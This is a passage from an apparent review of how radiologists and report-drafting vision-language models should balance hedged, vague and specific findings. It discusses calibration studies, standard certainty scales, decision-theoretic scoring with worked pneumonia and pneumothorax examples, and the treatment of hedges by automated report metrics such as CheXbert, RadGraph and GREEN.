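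Later surveys, which offered fixed probability ranges, found more agreement. Gunn, Tuttle and colleagues (2016), in *Differing Interpretations of Report Terminology Between Primary Care Physicians and Radiologists*, asked both groups what probability of cancer spread each of ten phrases conveyed. Many in both groups put "cannot exclude" and "may represent" at the bottom of the scale. The significant differences were in stronger phrases, such as "consistent with" and "suspicious for", which radiologists took to mean a higher probability than primary care physicians did. Grant, O'Reilly and colleagues (2021), in *Are We Speaking the Same Language?*, compared 32 radiologists with 42 emergency physicians and found a significant difference on only one of 18 phrases, "compatible with". With so few respondents, the survey could have missed smaller differences.

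These two surveys weaken one part of the case for commitment. Clinicians seem to understand "cannot exclude" roughly as radiologists intend it, and they misunderstand firm-sounding phrases more. But a clinician who knows that "cannot exclude" means a low probability may still not know whether to order another test.

Context also changes what a phrase means. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports (2025)* points out that "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" convey different degrees of certainty, because the second draws on evidence from outside the image.

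The phrases radiologists use to express certainty may also not match how often disease is present. In *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024) paired 2,662 chest X-ray reports with CT reports and treated the CT as the truth. When radiologists wrote "possibly", disease was present more often than the word implies, and when they wrote "likely", it was present less often. They also tended to be underconfident about atelectasis and overconfident about infection, the two candidates in the feverish patient's case. A language model extracted the diagnoses from the reports with some errors, so the exact size of these gaps is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that radiologists could commit more on some findings and should commit less on others.

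### Standard scales and training

One remedy is to give each phrase a fixed meaning. In *How sure are you, doctor?*, Panicek and Hricak (2016) describe a set of phrases they developed in 2009 and print in every report so that the reader can look up what each one means. In *How certain are radiologists*, Lakhani, Sundaram and colleagues later had 54 radiologists rate 26 common terms on a similar scale, where 5 means above 90%, 4 about 75%, 3 about 50%, 2 about 25% and 1 below 10%.

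| Phrase | Meaning on Panicek and Hricak's scale | Average rating by 54 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| "Consistent with" | Above 90% | 4.60 |
| "Probable" (rated as "probably") | About 75% | 3.70 |
| "Possible" (rated as "possibly") | About 50% | 2.77 |
| "Unlikely" | Below 10% | 1.84 |

The ratings fit the scale well except for "unlikely", which the radiologists placed closer to 25% than 10%. Of the 26 terms, they disagreed most about "not excluded", which had an average rating of 1.56.

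Hospitals can get radiologists to use such scales, but it takes time. *Communication in radiology* reports that Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York introduced its standard phrases over five years and eventually won broad support. Where use was voluntary, uptake rose only modestly to moderately, according to *Degree of Uncertainty in Reporting Imaging Findings for Necrotizing Enterocolitis*. The same paper cites studies in which radiologists' certainty scores tracked what pathologists later found, for appendicitis on CT and for the spread of prostate cancer on MRI. A graded statement of doubt can therefore be informative. Liu and colleagues object that the categories are often too broad to help the treating clinician, and that a fixed vocabulary misses other sources of doubt, such as a technically poor scan.

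Another remedy is training. Zafar and colleagues held two teaching sessions on certainty phrases at a hospital in Karachi and counted the phrases in samples of CT and MRI reports before and after. The table gives their counts as phrases per report because the samples differed in size.

| Sample | Reports | High certainty, such as "likely" | Intermediate, such as "possible" | Low, such as "unlikely" |
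|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 0.58 | 1.30 | 0.18 |
| After first session | 50 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| After second session | 50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

The radiologists dropped more than half of the intermediate-certainty phrases per report but didn't use more high-certainty ones. Zafar and colleagues describe this as an improvement in diagnostic confidence, but they counted only words and didn't check whether the firmer reports were correct. The diseases and the radiologists' experience also varied between samples, so training may not explain the whole change. If some of the dropped phrases, such as "possible", reflected real doubt, removing them made the reports easier to read but less accurate.

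### Whether hedging protects against lawsuits

Fear of lawsuits is one reason radiologists hedge. McCoubrie writes that there is evidence that hedging doesn't protect them, and cites Mezrich (2019), *Hiding in the Hedges*. That article is an overview of malpractice law with practical tips, so it is weaker support than a comparison of lawsuits against radiologists who hedge and those who commit.

Health Imaging's *5 tips to minimize malpractice risks in radiology* even quotes Mezrich as saying that recommending suitable follow-up "can be protective", because it puts the onus back on the referring clinician. McCoubrie warns radiologists against recommending follow-up as a substitute for making a decision, but this protection gives a radiologist worried about lawsuits a reason to do so.

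McCoubrie also notes that most claims over poor communication arise because the radiologist failed to stress that an abnormality was urgent or unexpected. A radiologist can stress this and still admit doubt about the cause.

Developers train report-drafting VLMs on the reports of radiologists who fear lawsuits. A model could therefore learn to write "cannot exclude" where radiologists habitually write it, whether or not the image is unclear.

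### Why a specific draft is easier to check

The complaint about vague human reports doesn't carry over directly to AI drafts. A radiologist who hedges leaves the decision to someone who is usually less able to make it, whereas a vague VLM draft leaves it to a radiologist who has the scan open and may well be better able to decide than the model.

A radiologist can check a specific claim against the image. Given "right lower lobe pneumonia", the radiologist knows where to look and what to look for, and can correct the claim by changing a word. "Abnormality in the right lung" is hard to fault, but the radiologist still has to find the patch, identify it and write the sentence. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* compares editing an AI draft to a senior radiologist's checking and editing of a trainee's report. A trainee who wrote only "abnormality in the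 right lung" would not save the senior radiologist much work.

Suppose it takes c seconds to check a specific claim and w seconds to write one, whether from a vague draft or to replace a wrong claim. If the model's claim has probability p of being right, the specific draft takes c + (1 − p)w seconds on average, and the vague one takes w. The specific draft is faster if

p > c / w

If checking an answer takes 5 seconds and writing one takes 20, the model saves work as long as it is right more than a quarter of the time. The 54% chance of pneumonia in the feverish patient's case is well above that threshold.

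But a reviewer may miss a wrong claim. If this happens with probability m, a share (1 − p)m of reports go out with the model's error. At p = 54%, that is about 5% of reports if the reviewer misses one wrong claim in ten, and 23% if the reviewer misses half. The specific draft is safer only if this share, plus the share of reports in which the reviewer wrongly changes a right answer, is lower than the radiologist's own error rate when starting from a vague draft. Experiments on how readers respond to AI confidence give some evidence about the size of m.

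Researchers have tested parts of this argument. *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* reports that in routine practice, AI drafts cut the median time to produce a chest X-ray report from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. For normal films, the median fell to 12 seconds. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review, describes a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI assistance shortened reading only for films that the AI marked as normal. The savings are largest where the radiologist has least to complete or correct, which fits the argument. However, these studies compared work with and without AI, not specific drafts with vague ones, so the claim that vague drafts take more time remains an assumption.

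Indirect evidence also suggests that reviewers can locate errors in detailed text. Radiologists who marked errors in CT reports that Corbière and colleagues had altered tied 94.5% of those errors to a particular line. This shows that a reviewer who notices an error can usually point to the faulty words, but it doesn't show how many errors a busy radiologist would notice.

A radiologist can confirm on the X-ray that the patch is in the right lower lobe and contains air bronchograms, but not that pneumonia caused it, however specific that diagnosis is. The argument that detail makes a draft easier to check therefore supports detailed descriptions of what is visible more strongly than it supports a diagnosis. Detail also doesn't protect against omissions, because the radiologist has no line to check for a finding that the draft leaves out.

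When a clinician consults a VLM without a radiologist, a specific answer is less of a safeguard because the clinician may not be able to check "right lower lobe pneumonia" against the film. But a vague answer leaves the decision to someone who may be worse than the model at reading the image.

### Whether a model has earned the right to commit

One objection is that a radiologist's commitment is valuable because of the skill behind it, whereas a VLM can write the same "right lower lobe pneumonia" with much less to support it. McCoubrie notes that radiologists can hedge less when they have a good clinical history and a clear question, and a model that receives only the X-ray has neither.

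For chest X-rays, the gap in skill between AI and radiologists may be small. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting (2025)* tested MAIRA-X, a drafting system, with three radiologists rating each report. They found sentences with errors in 12.3% of the AI reports and 11.0% of the radiologists' reports, a difference within the margin of error. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a review, describes another large study in which 11.3% of AI reports and 9.7% of radiologists' reports contained false findings, according to evaluators, and 18.5% and 17.8%, respectively, missed findings.

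Similar averages don't prove that a model's errors are equally harmful or equally easy to spot. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* argues that fully automated systems aren't yet reliable enough to use without careful review. The results also cover only chest X-rays, and the open model described earlier rarely named the right disease on CT and MRI without a list to choose from.

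Advocates of commitment can reply that a lack of skill is a reason to improve the model or restrict its use, not to make its reports vague. A model that writes only "abnormality in the right lung" never gives a wrong diagnosis, so its developers and users may not discover that it can't distinguish pneumonia from atelectasis. If it names a diagnosis, they can count its mistakes, then retrain it or limit it to the findings it handles well.

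This is a good answer when the weakness lies in the model, but not when the image contains too little information to decide. McCoubrie's own standard then requires an explicit statement of doubt. Restricting the model case by case also amounts to abstention, which advocates of caution recommend, and it works only if the model can identify doubtful cases. The two sides still disagree when the model can identify an opacity with confidence but not its cause. Advocates of caution would have the model report only "right lower lobe opacity", while advocates of commitment would have it add that pneumonia is the more likely cause and explain why this is uncertain.

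## The case for weighing detail against consequences

When a vision-language model can identify an opacity but not its cause, a hospital could choose between "right lower lobe opacity" and "right lower lobe pneumonia" by considering how each answer would affect the patient. On this view, the best answer is the most detailed one whose expected benefit to the patient exceeds its expected harm, so neither caution nor commitment is better in general. The best answer for the same image can therefore differ, for example when the patient is too frail to tolerate the wrong treatment or when no radiologist will check the answer.

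### Accuracy against informativeness

The idea comes from research on how people estimate numbers. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) proposed that people answering under uncertainty must trade accuracy against informativeness. A wide range is more likely to contain the truth than a narrow one, but it is less useful. They suggested the same trade-off applies to diagnosis.

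In *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, Yaniv and Foster (1997) describe one of their earlier experiments, in which people compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987: "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". The researchers told them that the true number was 159, which only the wide range included, but 90% still preferred the narrow one.

To explain this, Yaniv and Foster measure accuracy by dividing the error of a range's midpoint by the range's width. The narrow range's midpoint of 145 is off by 14 and its width is 10, so its ratio is 1.4. The wide range's midpoint is off by 16 and its width is 250, so its ratio is about 0.06. The wide range is far more accurate by this measure, so in their model the narrow one wins because it is more informative.

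People also lean toward detail when they give the answers. In the 1997 paper, 43 people gave ranges they were supposed to be 95% sure of, but the ranges contained the truth only 43% of the time. The typical person would have had to make the ranges 17 times wider to reach 95%. Yaniv and Foster suggest this is partly because a listener can tell at once whether an estimate is informative but learns only later whether it was accurate. Similarly, doctors notice immediately if a radiology report is vague, but they may find out days later, or never, that its diagnosis was wrong.

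The problem is worst for people who know little about the question. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that such people often gave more precise answers than their own confidence justified, even though they could make their answers as broad as they liked. Any answer they were confident in would have been too broad to be worth giving. People could avoid this conflict between confidence and precision when they were allowed to answer "don't know".

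These experiments show which answers people prefer, and those aren't always the ones that help them. An estimate of "140 to 150" is wrong when the true figure is 159, but it is close enough to be useful. But a wrong diagnosis can seem close to the right one and still be useless, as when a doctor treats atelectasis as pneumonia. A rule for medical answers therefore has to take consequences into account as well as preferences.

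### Retreating to a broader category

In *Hedging Your Bets* (2012), Deng, Krause and colleagues built the trade-off into a method for image recognition. They arranged object classes in a hierarchy, in which a kangaroo is a mammal, a mammal is an animal, and everything is an "entity". An answer counts as correct if it names the true class or any broader category that contains it. A program that always answered "entity" would never be wrong, so they also had to reward detail.

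Their program first estimates the probability of every specific class. It adds these up to get the probability of each broader category. A correct answer earns a reward equal to the information it provides:

reward = log₂(number of specific classes) − log₂(number of classes in the chosen category)

With 1,000 classes, naming the exact one earns about 10 bits, a correct category of 100 classes earns about 3.3, and "entity" earns nothing. The user then sets a minimum accuracy, such as 90%. To meet it, the program adds the same bonus, λ, to the reward of every category and picks the category with the highest value of

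probability × (reward + λ)

A larger λ makes the rewards more alike, so probability matters more and the program chooses broader categories more often. It searches for the λ that just meets the accuracy target.

On a test with 1,000 classes, a conventional classifier that always named a specific class was right 41.5% of the time. With a 90% accuracy target, Deng and colleagues' program gave a specific class for 28% of images, an intermediate category for 55%, and "entity", effectively an abstention, for 17%. Even without an accuracy target, allowing broader answers raised accuracy to 70.5% and slightly increased the total correct information, because many of the conventional classifier's specific answers were wrong.

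However, the number of bits an answer provides is a poor measure of its clinical value. If pneumonia and atelectasis are the only possible diagnoses and are equally likely, choosing correctly between them provides one bit, but the treatment depends on it. Identifying which of sixteen equally likely harmless scars a patient has would provide four bits, though it would not affect treatment. Deng and colleagues' method can take clinical value into account because it works with any reward that isn't negative.

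A VLM may also be unreliable when asked for a less specific answer. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, gave VLMs about a million four-option questions about ordinary images at different levels of a hierarchy. On plants, the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B picked the right species 55% of the time, but it was right at every level, from the broadest group down to the species, for only 33% of images. A model can, for example, recognize an anemone fish but fail to recognize it as a vertebrate. Getting every level right is a strict test, and these figures may not hold for X-rays. Still, it would be safer to derive "opacity" from "pneumonia" by a fixed rule, or to add up probabilities as Deng and colleagues do, than to ask the model again in broader terms.

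### The pneumonia case in numbers

To apply the idea to the feverish patient, suppose that "right lower lobe pneumonia" has a 60% chance of being right, a little above the 54% in the original case, and is worth 1 point if it is. "Right lower lobe opacity" has a 90% chance and is worth 0.5, because it leaves the doctor to work out the cause. Either answer costs L points if it is wrong. The expected scores are:

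- Pneumonia: 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × L = 0.6 − 0.4L
- Opacity: 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × L = 0.45 − 0.1L

The diagnosis scores higher if 0.15 > 0.3L, so L must be below 0.5. Naming pneumonia is therefore the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than half as much harm as a correct diagnosis does good. If a blood test raises the probability of pneumonia from 60% to 80%, the diagnosis scores 0.8 − 0.2L. It then scores higher if 0.35 > 0.1L, so the limit on L rises to 3.5.

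| Cost of an error, L | "Pneumonia" at 60% | "Pneumonia" at 80% | "Opacity" at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 5 | −1.40 | −0.20 | −0.05 |

Abstaining scores zero, so at L = 5 the model should pass the case to a radiologist. Chow's rule leads to the same decision, but it compares each answer only with abstaining. At L = 1, the 60% diagnosis has an expected score of 0.20, which is better than abstaining, but "opacity" scores 0.35. The model should therefore add a detail only if it raises the expected score above that of the next broader answer.

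An answer with probability p and reward r has an expected score of pr − (1 − p)L, which equals p(r + L) − L. Since the final L is the same for every answer, the best answer is the one with the highest p(r + L). This is the formula in *Hedging Your Bets*, with L in place of λ. A hospital that sets an accuracy target like Deng and colleagues', such as 90%, is therefore also setting a penalty for errors, even if it never states one.

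The value of the broad answer matters as much as the penalty for an error. If "opacity" is worth 0.3 instead of 0.5, perhaps because no radiologist is available to identify the cause, the 60% diagnosis has the higher expected score until L reaches 1.1, rather than 0.5. If "opacity" is worth 0.7, its expected score is 0.63 − 0.1L, and the diagnosis scores lower even when L is 0.

A hedged diagnosis could score higher than both "opacity" and the 60% diagnosis. "Right lower lobe opacity, more likely pneumonia than collapse" is wrong about as rarely as "opacity" if it states the odds correctly. If it gives the doctor most of the benefit of a diagnosis, say 0.8 points, its expected score is 0.72 − 0.1L, which is higher than the other two at every L. The 0.8 is a guess about how doctors will use the hedged answer. If they treat "more likely pneumonia" the same as "pneumonia", the hedge offers no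 protection when the cause is something else.

### Choosing the level of detail claim by claim

A drafted report contains many claims, and the evidence may support some better than others. Two groups have tested systems that adjust each claim separately, but they used general factual text rather than medical reports.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, split a model's answer into single claims and prompted the model for its confidence in each. For each doubtful claim, the model wrote a series of broader versions, and the system kept the most specific one that exceeded a confidence threshold. They compared this method with deleting doubtful claims while retaining the same amount of information. Averaged over five models, broadening claims reduced the error rate by 21% on biographies and 13% on questions about other subjects. They warn that medical text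 would need its own definitions of error and of retained information.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, score each claim much as in the pneumonia calculation. A supported specific claim earns 1, a supported broad one 0.6, an omitted one 0, and an unsupported claim of either kind costs 1. They tried several ways of editing the same 2,280 answers, which contained 11,705 claims:

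| Method | Average score per claim |
|---|---|
| No editing | 0.846 |
| Withhold the whole answer if it is doubtful | 0.607 |
| Delete doubtful claims | 0.902 |
| Broaden doubtful claims, delete if still doubtful | 0.913 |

Withholding whole answers did worst because it discarded many good claims along with the bad ones. This suggests a VLM shouldn't withhold an entire report over one doubtful finding. Broadening claims was only slightly better than deleting them, but 92% of the original claims were already supported, so there was little to improve. The scores also depend on weights the researchers chose. With those weights, the feverish patient's 60% diagnosis would score 0.20 and "opacity" 0.44.

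Scoring an omitted claim as zero is harder to defend in radiology, where doctors tend to infer that a disease is absent if the report doesn't mention it.

### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

A pneumothorax can become life-threatening within minutes if the trapped air starts to compress the heart. Suppose a VLM sees a faint line that has a 10% chance of being one. If the model names a pneumothorax that isn't there, the false alarm costs F. If it leaves out one that is there, the miss costs M. Naming it has the lower expected cost if

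(1 − p) × F < p × M

which means that p must be above F / (F + M). If a miss is 19 times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%, so the model should mention the faint line. Over 100 such films, mentioning it every time would cause 90 false alarms, at a cost of 90F. Leaving it out every time would miss 10 pneumothoraces, at a cost of 190F.

The ratio of 19 is invented for this example, but researchers use similar ratios for other diseases. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) covers thresholds from 5% to 30% for sending a breast cell sample to an expert. At 5%, a missed cancer counts 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral, and at 30% it counts about 2.3 times as much.

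Saying more can thus be the better choice when an error could do serious harm. In the pneumonia calculation, a larger L made the broad answer better because the main danger was a wrong diagnosis, but with a possible pneumothorax, the main danger is failing to mention it.

The harm from a false alarm, F, also depends on the wording. If "Possible small pneumothorax, suggest repeat film" is wrong, the patient gets another X-ray. A flat "pneumothorax" might lead a doctor to put a drain through the patient's chest wall, which can cause injury. Because a hedge lowers F, the finding is worth mentioning at a lower probability. For an urgent condition, the best policy may therefore be to report even unlikely findings, but in cautious wording.

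The rule treats each film separately, but the effects of false alarms accumulate. At a 5% threshold, the least certain alarms will be wrong 19 times out of 20. If radiologists start skipping these alarms, each one becomes less likely to save a patient who does have a pneumothorax. A hospital would have to include that effect in F or set a higher threshold.

### Comparing two systems by net benefit

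Hospitals can use the same ratio to compare whole systems. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, scores a test by its net benefit. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares net benefit to a wine importer's profit. The importer buys in euros and sells in dollars, and so needs an exchange rate to calculate the profit. In diagnosis, the income is the disease found, the expense is the false alarms, and the exchange rate is the number of false alarms worth accepting to find one more case.

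The exchange rate comes from a threshold probability t, the lowest chance of disease at which a doctor would act. Vickers and colleagues use the example of a doctor who would do at most ten prostate biopsies to find one aggressive cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, which has odds of 1 to 9, so missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For n patients,

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

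Suppose two vision-language models read the same 1,000 chest X-rays, 50 of which show a pneumothorax. The cautious model finds 30 of the 50 and raises 20 false alarms, while the assertive one finds 45 and raises 200. The table also includes programs that report a pneumothorax on every X-ray or on none.

| System | Found | False alarms | Net benefit per 1,000 films at t = 5% | Net benefit per 1,000 films at t = 10% |
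|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 30 | 20 | 28.9 | 27.8 |
| Assertive | 45 | 200 | 34.5 | 22.8 |
| Always names it | 50 | 950 | 0 | −55.6 |
| Never names it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A net benefit of 34.5 is equivalent to finding 34.5 pneumothoraces with no false alarms. The assertive system is better at a 5% threshold and the cautious one at 10%. The assertive system finds 15 more cases but raises 180 more false alarms, or 12 for each extra case. It is therefore better for a hospital that would accept more than 12 false alarms to find one more pneumothorax, which corresponds to a threshold below about 7.7%.

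Net benefit also helps identify systems that look good only because disease is rare. The program that printed "no pneumonia" for all 111 emergency patients was more accurate than the X-ray readings, but its net benefit is zero at any threshold because it never flags a patient. At a 10% threshold, the readings have a net benefit of 3.0 per 100 patients. They are the worse choice only at thresholds below about 4%, where it would be better to treat every patient as a possible pneumonia case.

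Researchers have applied the method to AI for medical images, and the result can differ from one finding to the next. *Diagnostic Performance of AI-Based Cloud Software Regarding the Detection of Endodontic Findings* (2026) tested software that reads three-dimensional dental scans. The software had a positive net benefit for missed root canals and for fillings that were too short or too long. But 72% of the teeth had a lesion at the tip of the root, and for that finding, assuming that every tooth had one was mostly better than using the software.

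*Externally Validated Deep Learning Analysis of Chest Radiographs* (2026) tested a model that sorts chest X-rays into COVID-19, viral pneumonia and normal. The model's net benefit was positive for COVID-19 at moderate thresholds but limited or negligible for the other two classes. The paper attributes the low benefit for those classes to the limited value of acting on a cause inferred from the X-ray alone. This supports reporting only "opacity", without a cause, for some patients, although the thresholds were hypothetical and the study didn't track what doctors did.

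Testers can't judge the level of detail from net benefit alone, because it counts each finding as either named or not named. To score "abnormality in the right lung", they must first decide whether the phrase would lead a doctor to treat for pneumonia.

### A score for detail and correctness

A measure from work on ordinary photographs does grade the level of detail. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi and colleagues, 2026) studies models that name the object in a picture without a list of options. A language model grades each answer against the true label. The last column shows how the grades might apply to the feverish patient if the correct diagnosis is pneumonia.

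| Grade | Photograph of a golden-winged warbler | Score | Possible chest X-ray equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Blue-winged warbler" | None | "Right lower lobe atelectasis" |
| Abstain | "I don't know" | 1 | "I cannot tell" |
| Generic | "Bird" | 2 | "Abnormal lung" |
| Less specific | "Warbler" | 3 | "Right lower lobe opacity" |
| Specific | "Golden-winged warbler" | 4 | "Right lower lobe pneumonia" |

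A sixth grade, "more specific", covers correct answers that are narrower than the label and also scores 4. Correctness is the share of answers that aren't wrong, so abstentions count in its favor. Specificity, which here means detail and not diagnostic specificity, is the average score of the answers that aren't wrong, divided by 4. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two:

2 × specificity × correctness / (specificity + correctness)

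The harmonic mean is close to the lower of the two numbers when they are far apart, so a model can't get a high score from detail or correctness alone.

Angheben and colleagues found that the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B was usually correct but too general. On cars and aircraft, about 75% of its answers were generic. When they ran the model 64 times per image and kept the best answer, the answers they kept were much more detailed and almost never wrong. Picking the best answer required already knowing the correct one, so this performance can't be achieved in practice, but the result suggests that the model could give more specific correct answers than it usually did.

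They then trained the model on bird photographs. The training rewarded an answer if it was correct and at least as detailed as the best of the model's ten attempts at that image. This avoids pushing the model toward details it can't recognize. The results on flowers, food and pets were:

| Version | Specificity | Correctness | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.742 | 0.846 | 0.790 |
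| Told to "be specific" | 0.816 | 0.832 | 0.822 |
| Rewarded only for exact answers | 0.875 | 0.785 | 0.825 |
| Rewarded for its best achievable detail | 0.920 | 0.848 | 0.883 |

The last version became more detailed without becoming less correct, so detail and correctness don't always conflict. They did conflict on cars and aircraft, where the share of wrong answers rose from 8.1% to 14.5%.

Before using this measure on scans, radiologists would need to agree on a hierarchy of findings, so that graders could tell whether "opacity" is generic or merely less specific than "pneumonia". A single hierarchy might not be enough, because "right lower lobe abnormality" gives the location but not the disease, while "pneumonia" gives the disease but not the location. Negative statements also reverse the order, since "no acute abnormality" is broader than "no pneumonia" but rules out more. And a report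 can contain many findings and leave others out, whereas the photographs each have one label.

The rule for grading answers that list alternatives would also have to change. Angheben and colleagues instruct the grader to mark an answer with several options, such as "robin or cardinal", as wrong. Under that rule, "pneumonia or atelectasis" would count as an error even when the two can't be distinguished on the film and both are worth investigating.

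### Whether the harmonic mean hides the costs

The formula contains an implicit penalty for errors, though the lack of a visible one can make it seem more objective than a calculation with L. It can give the same score to two models that few doctors would consider equally safe. A model that answers "abnormal lung" for every abnormal film has a correctness of 1 and a specificity of 0.5, so it scores 0.67. A model that always names an exact disease and is wrong half the time has a correctness of 0.5 and a specificity of 1, and it also scores 0.67. Similarly, a model that always abstains scores 0.40, the same as one that always names an exact disease and is wrong for three patients out of four.

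The trade-off between specificity and correctness also changes with the model. On cars and aircraft, the original Qwen model had a correctness of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.56. With those scores, gaining one percentage point of specificity makes up for losing about 2.7 points of correctness. After training, the two scores were closer, and the same gain makes up for losing about 1.1 points. But the harm a wrong diagnosis does to a patient doesn't depend on the model's average level of detail.

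Any ranking of answers involves weighing detail against consequences. In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) sort free-text answers into eight ordered classes and rank an incomplete answer above a complete one with a false addition. They let users change the order of some neighboring classes to suit the application. Radiologists might well need to do this, since a report that omits a pneumothorax can be worse than a complete one that also falsely reports a harmless cyst.

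### Who sets the costs

The most direct objection to this approach comes from *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* (2019), a study of breast radiotherapy, which says that the gain from a right decision and the loss from a wrong one are usually unknown and impossible to measure. Vickers and colleagues answer that a doctor can't avoid choosing a threshold. If a model gives a 40% risk of cancer and nobody can say whether that is high or low, the model doesn't help in deciding whether to do a biopsy.

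People also don't need to agree on an exact threshold. Vickers and colleagues recommend plotting net benefit across the range of thresholds that reasonable doctors might hold, and choosing a system if it is best throughout that range. In the pneumothorax example, doctors whose thresholds run from 2% to 6% would all prefer the assertive system to the cautious one. If their thresholds run from 5% to 10%, they would disagree, but they would know the dispute is about whether finding one more case is worth 12 false alarms.

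Someone still has to choose the threshold, and those who might choose it have different interests. A vendor might set it high because false alarms annoy customers, while a hospital might want it low because it fears missing a diagnosis. Patients bear the consequences of both kinds of error but are unlikely to see what threshold was chosen.

The consequences of an error also differ between patients. Vickers and colleagues describe a man with young children who would accept an unnecessary biopsy to catch a cancer early, and an older patient whose doctor doubts that early detection would help. The available treatment matters too. In another of their examples, a drug causes side effects as bad as a heart attack in 1% of patients. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, it is worth taking only when a patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevents 20%, the threshold falls to 5%.

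A VLM given only the film lacks most of this information. The model could estimate the probability of each finding, and each hospital department could set its own thresholds for mentioning them. But leaving a finding out of a report would then mean different things in different departments. If one department mentions pneumothorax at 5% and another at 30%, a report that doesn't mention it is much more reassuring in the first. A clinician who works in both, or who receives a patient transferred from one to the other, would need to know which threshold the report used.

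All of this depends on the model's probabilities being right. Suppose the penalty for an error is L = 2 and the model assigns pneumonia a probability of 80% when the true probability is 60%. Under the model's probabilities, the expected score is 0.40 for the diagnosis and 0.25 for "opacity", so the model answers "pneumonia". The true expected score of that diagnosis is −0.20, which is worse than giving no answer.

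## How scoring methods treat vague, hedged and missing claims

Few developers of report-drafting models write down how heavily they would penalize a vague, wrong or missing claim. They compare versions of a model by its score on an automated metric, and the metric's rules set the penalties. If the metric ignores hedges, a developer who relies on it has no reason to prefer a model that hedges well.

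Current metrics compare the model's text with a reference report, so a model scores best when it is as certain about each finding as the radiologist was. They mostly don't reward caution or commitment for its own sake. They differ more in how they score answers that don't match the reference, such as a broader term, an extra hedge or a missing finding.

### Metrics that compare labels and words

CheXbert converts a chest X-ray report into 14 labels, including pneumonia, atelectasis and lung opacity, and marks each as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. Researchers run it on the model's report and the reference report, and usually summarize the agreement as an F1 score. This is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of conditions in the model's report that are also in the reference) and recall (the share of conditions in the reference that are also in the model's report).

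An F1 score requires a yes or no for each condition, so researchers have to count "uncertain" as present or absent. If they count it as present, "cannot exclude pneumonia" scores the same as "pneumonia". If they count it as absent, "may represent pneumonia" scores the same as "no pneumonia". Either way, expressing the right amount of doubt doesn't raise a model's score. A condition that an answer doesn't mention counts as absent, so "I cannot tell" also scores the same as "no pneumonia" on that label.

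A broad term gets credit only if it has its own label, as "opacity" does and "abnormality in the right lung" probably doesn't. Some researchers also drop most of the labels. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in counting only five: atelectasis, consolidation, edema, pleural effusion and an enlarged heart. Pneumonia isn't one of them, so in the feverish patient's case a correct diagnosis of pneumonia could get no credit, and a false one would be penalized only for missing the atelectasis.

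RadGraph F1 compares the reports word by word. A program picks out the anatomical terms and observations, tags each observation as present, absent or uncertain, and links it to the anatomy. The score depends on how many of these terms, tags and links match between the reports. "Opacity" and "pneumonia" are different words, so "opacity" gets no partial credit for the diagnosis, although "right lower lobe" still matches if both reports include it. A hedge changes the tag, so "possible pneumonia" matches "pneumonia" no better than "no pneumonia" does.

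A correct diagnosis can score zero if its wording differs from the reference. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) includes a neck X-ray whose reference described degenerative changes at length. A clinician accepted a model's answer, "Cervical spondylosis", as correct, but its RadGraph F1 was zero. On a shoulder X-ray, the answer "Cannot be determined from this image" also scored zero.

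### Metrics that use a language model

For newer metrics, a language model compares the two reports. In GREEN, it counts the findings that match and the clinically significant errors, using the six ReXVal categories described earlier. The score is

matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

None of the six categories covers certainty, as Li and colleagues point out, so a hedge affects the score only if the language model assigns it to one of them anyway. If nothing matches, the score is zero, the lowest possible. An abstention can therefore never score higher than a wrong report, which creates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

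Normal findings count as matches, so they can reduce the effect of a serious omission on the score. A model that misses one important finding but matches the reference on five normal ones scores 5/6, or 0.83. If it misses the same finding but matches on ten normal ones, it scores 10/11, or 0.91.

RadFact splits each report into phrases that contain one finding each, and a language model judges whether each phrase follows from the other report. If a model writes "right lower lobe opacity" and the reference report says "right lower lobe pneumonia", the model's phrase counts as accurate because it follows from the reference. But pneumonia doesn't follow from opacity, so the model's report has lower recall. High precision with low recall can mean that a model was right but vague, which a combined F1 score doesn't show. RadFact also doesn't weight findings by importance, so missing a pneumothorax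 lowers the score as much as missing a healed rib fracture.

CRIMSON weights errors by clinical significance and takes the patient's context into account, but it grades only abnormal findings, so a model can leave out normal findings without losing points. That is reasonable for most normal findings, but Corbière and colleagues object that the score also doesn't reflect the omission of one that answers the doctor's question, such as "no pulmonary embolism".

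### How RadMatch scores a report

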